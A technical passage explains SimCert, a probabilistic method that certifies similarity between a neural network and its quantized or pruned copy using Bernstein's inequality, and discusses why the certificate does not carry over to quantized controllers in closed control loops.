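An engineer can also compare a quantized network with its original using a probabilistic criterion instead of a worst-case one. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) call two networks similar if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the inputs in a region. A compressed network can therefore pass despite large deviations on rare inputs that would make it fail a worst-case test.

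SimCert follows both networks through their layers together and encloses the difference between their outputs between two linear functions of the input. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers and bounds the probability that these functions exceed ε. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality for this step, which considers only the range of a random variable. Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which also considers the variance:

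P(Z − E[Z] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2s² + 2Mt/3)),

where s² is the variance of Z and M its largest deviation from the mean. The outputs of a network and its compressed copy usually differ by a similar amount across a small region, so the variance is low and the bound is tighter. On a network for MNIST digits with three layers of 1,024 neurons, this enlarged the certified region at γ = 99.99% from a radius of 0.021 to 0.032. On an image classifier from which they had pruned 5% of the neurons, the radius was 0.37, compared with 0.31 for a worst-case method.

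SimCert's result does not guarantee the behaviour of a quantized controller, partly because its error formula includes the differences between the two networks' weights and biases but has no term for rounded activations or outputs. The formula therefore covers a copy of the network with quantized weights, which is still continuous, but omits the rounding that makes a policy jump. Adding an error of half a quantization step at each rounded value would account for this rounding, but would loosen the bounds.

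The other gap is harder to close because each action in a control loop affects the next measurement, so the inputs are not independent random draws. A loop can return to the same exceptional inputs again and again, for example on a limit cycle. If the inputs were independent random draws, the probability of at least one exceptional input in 1,000 steps at γ = 99.99% would be at most 9.5%, but this limit does not apply to a control loop. The earlier loop proofs require the difference bound to hold at every state in the invariant set, so a bound that holds for 99.99% of them is not enough.
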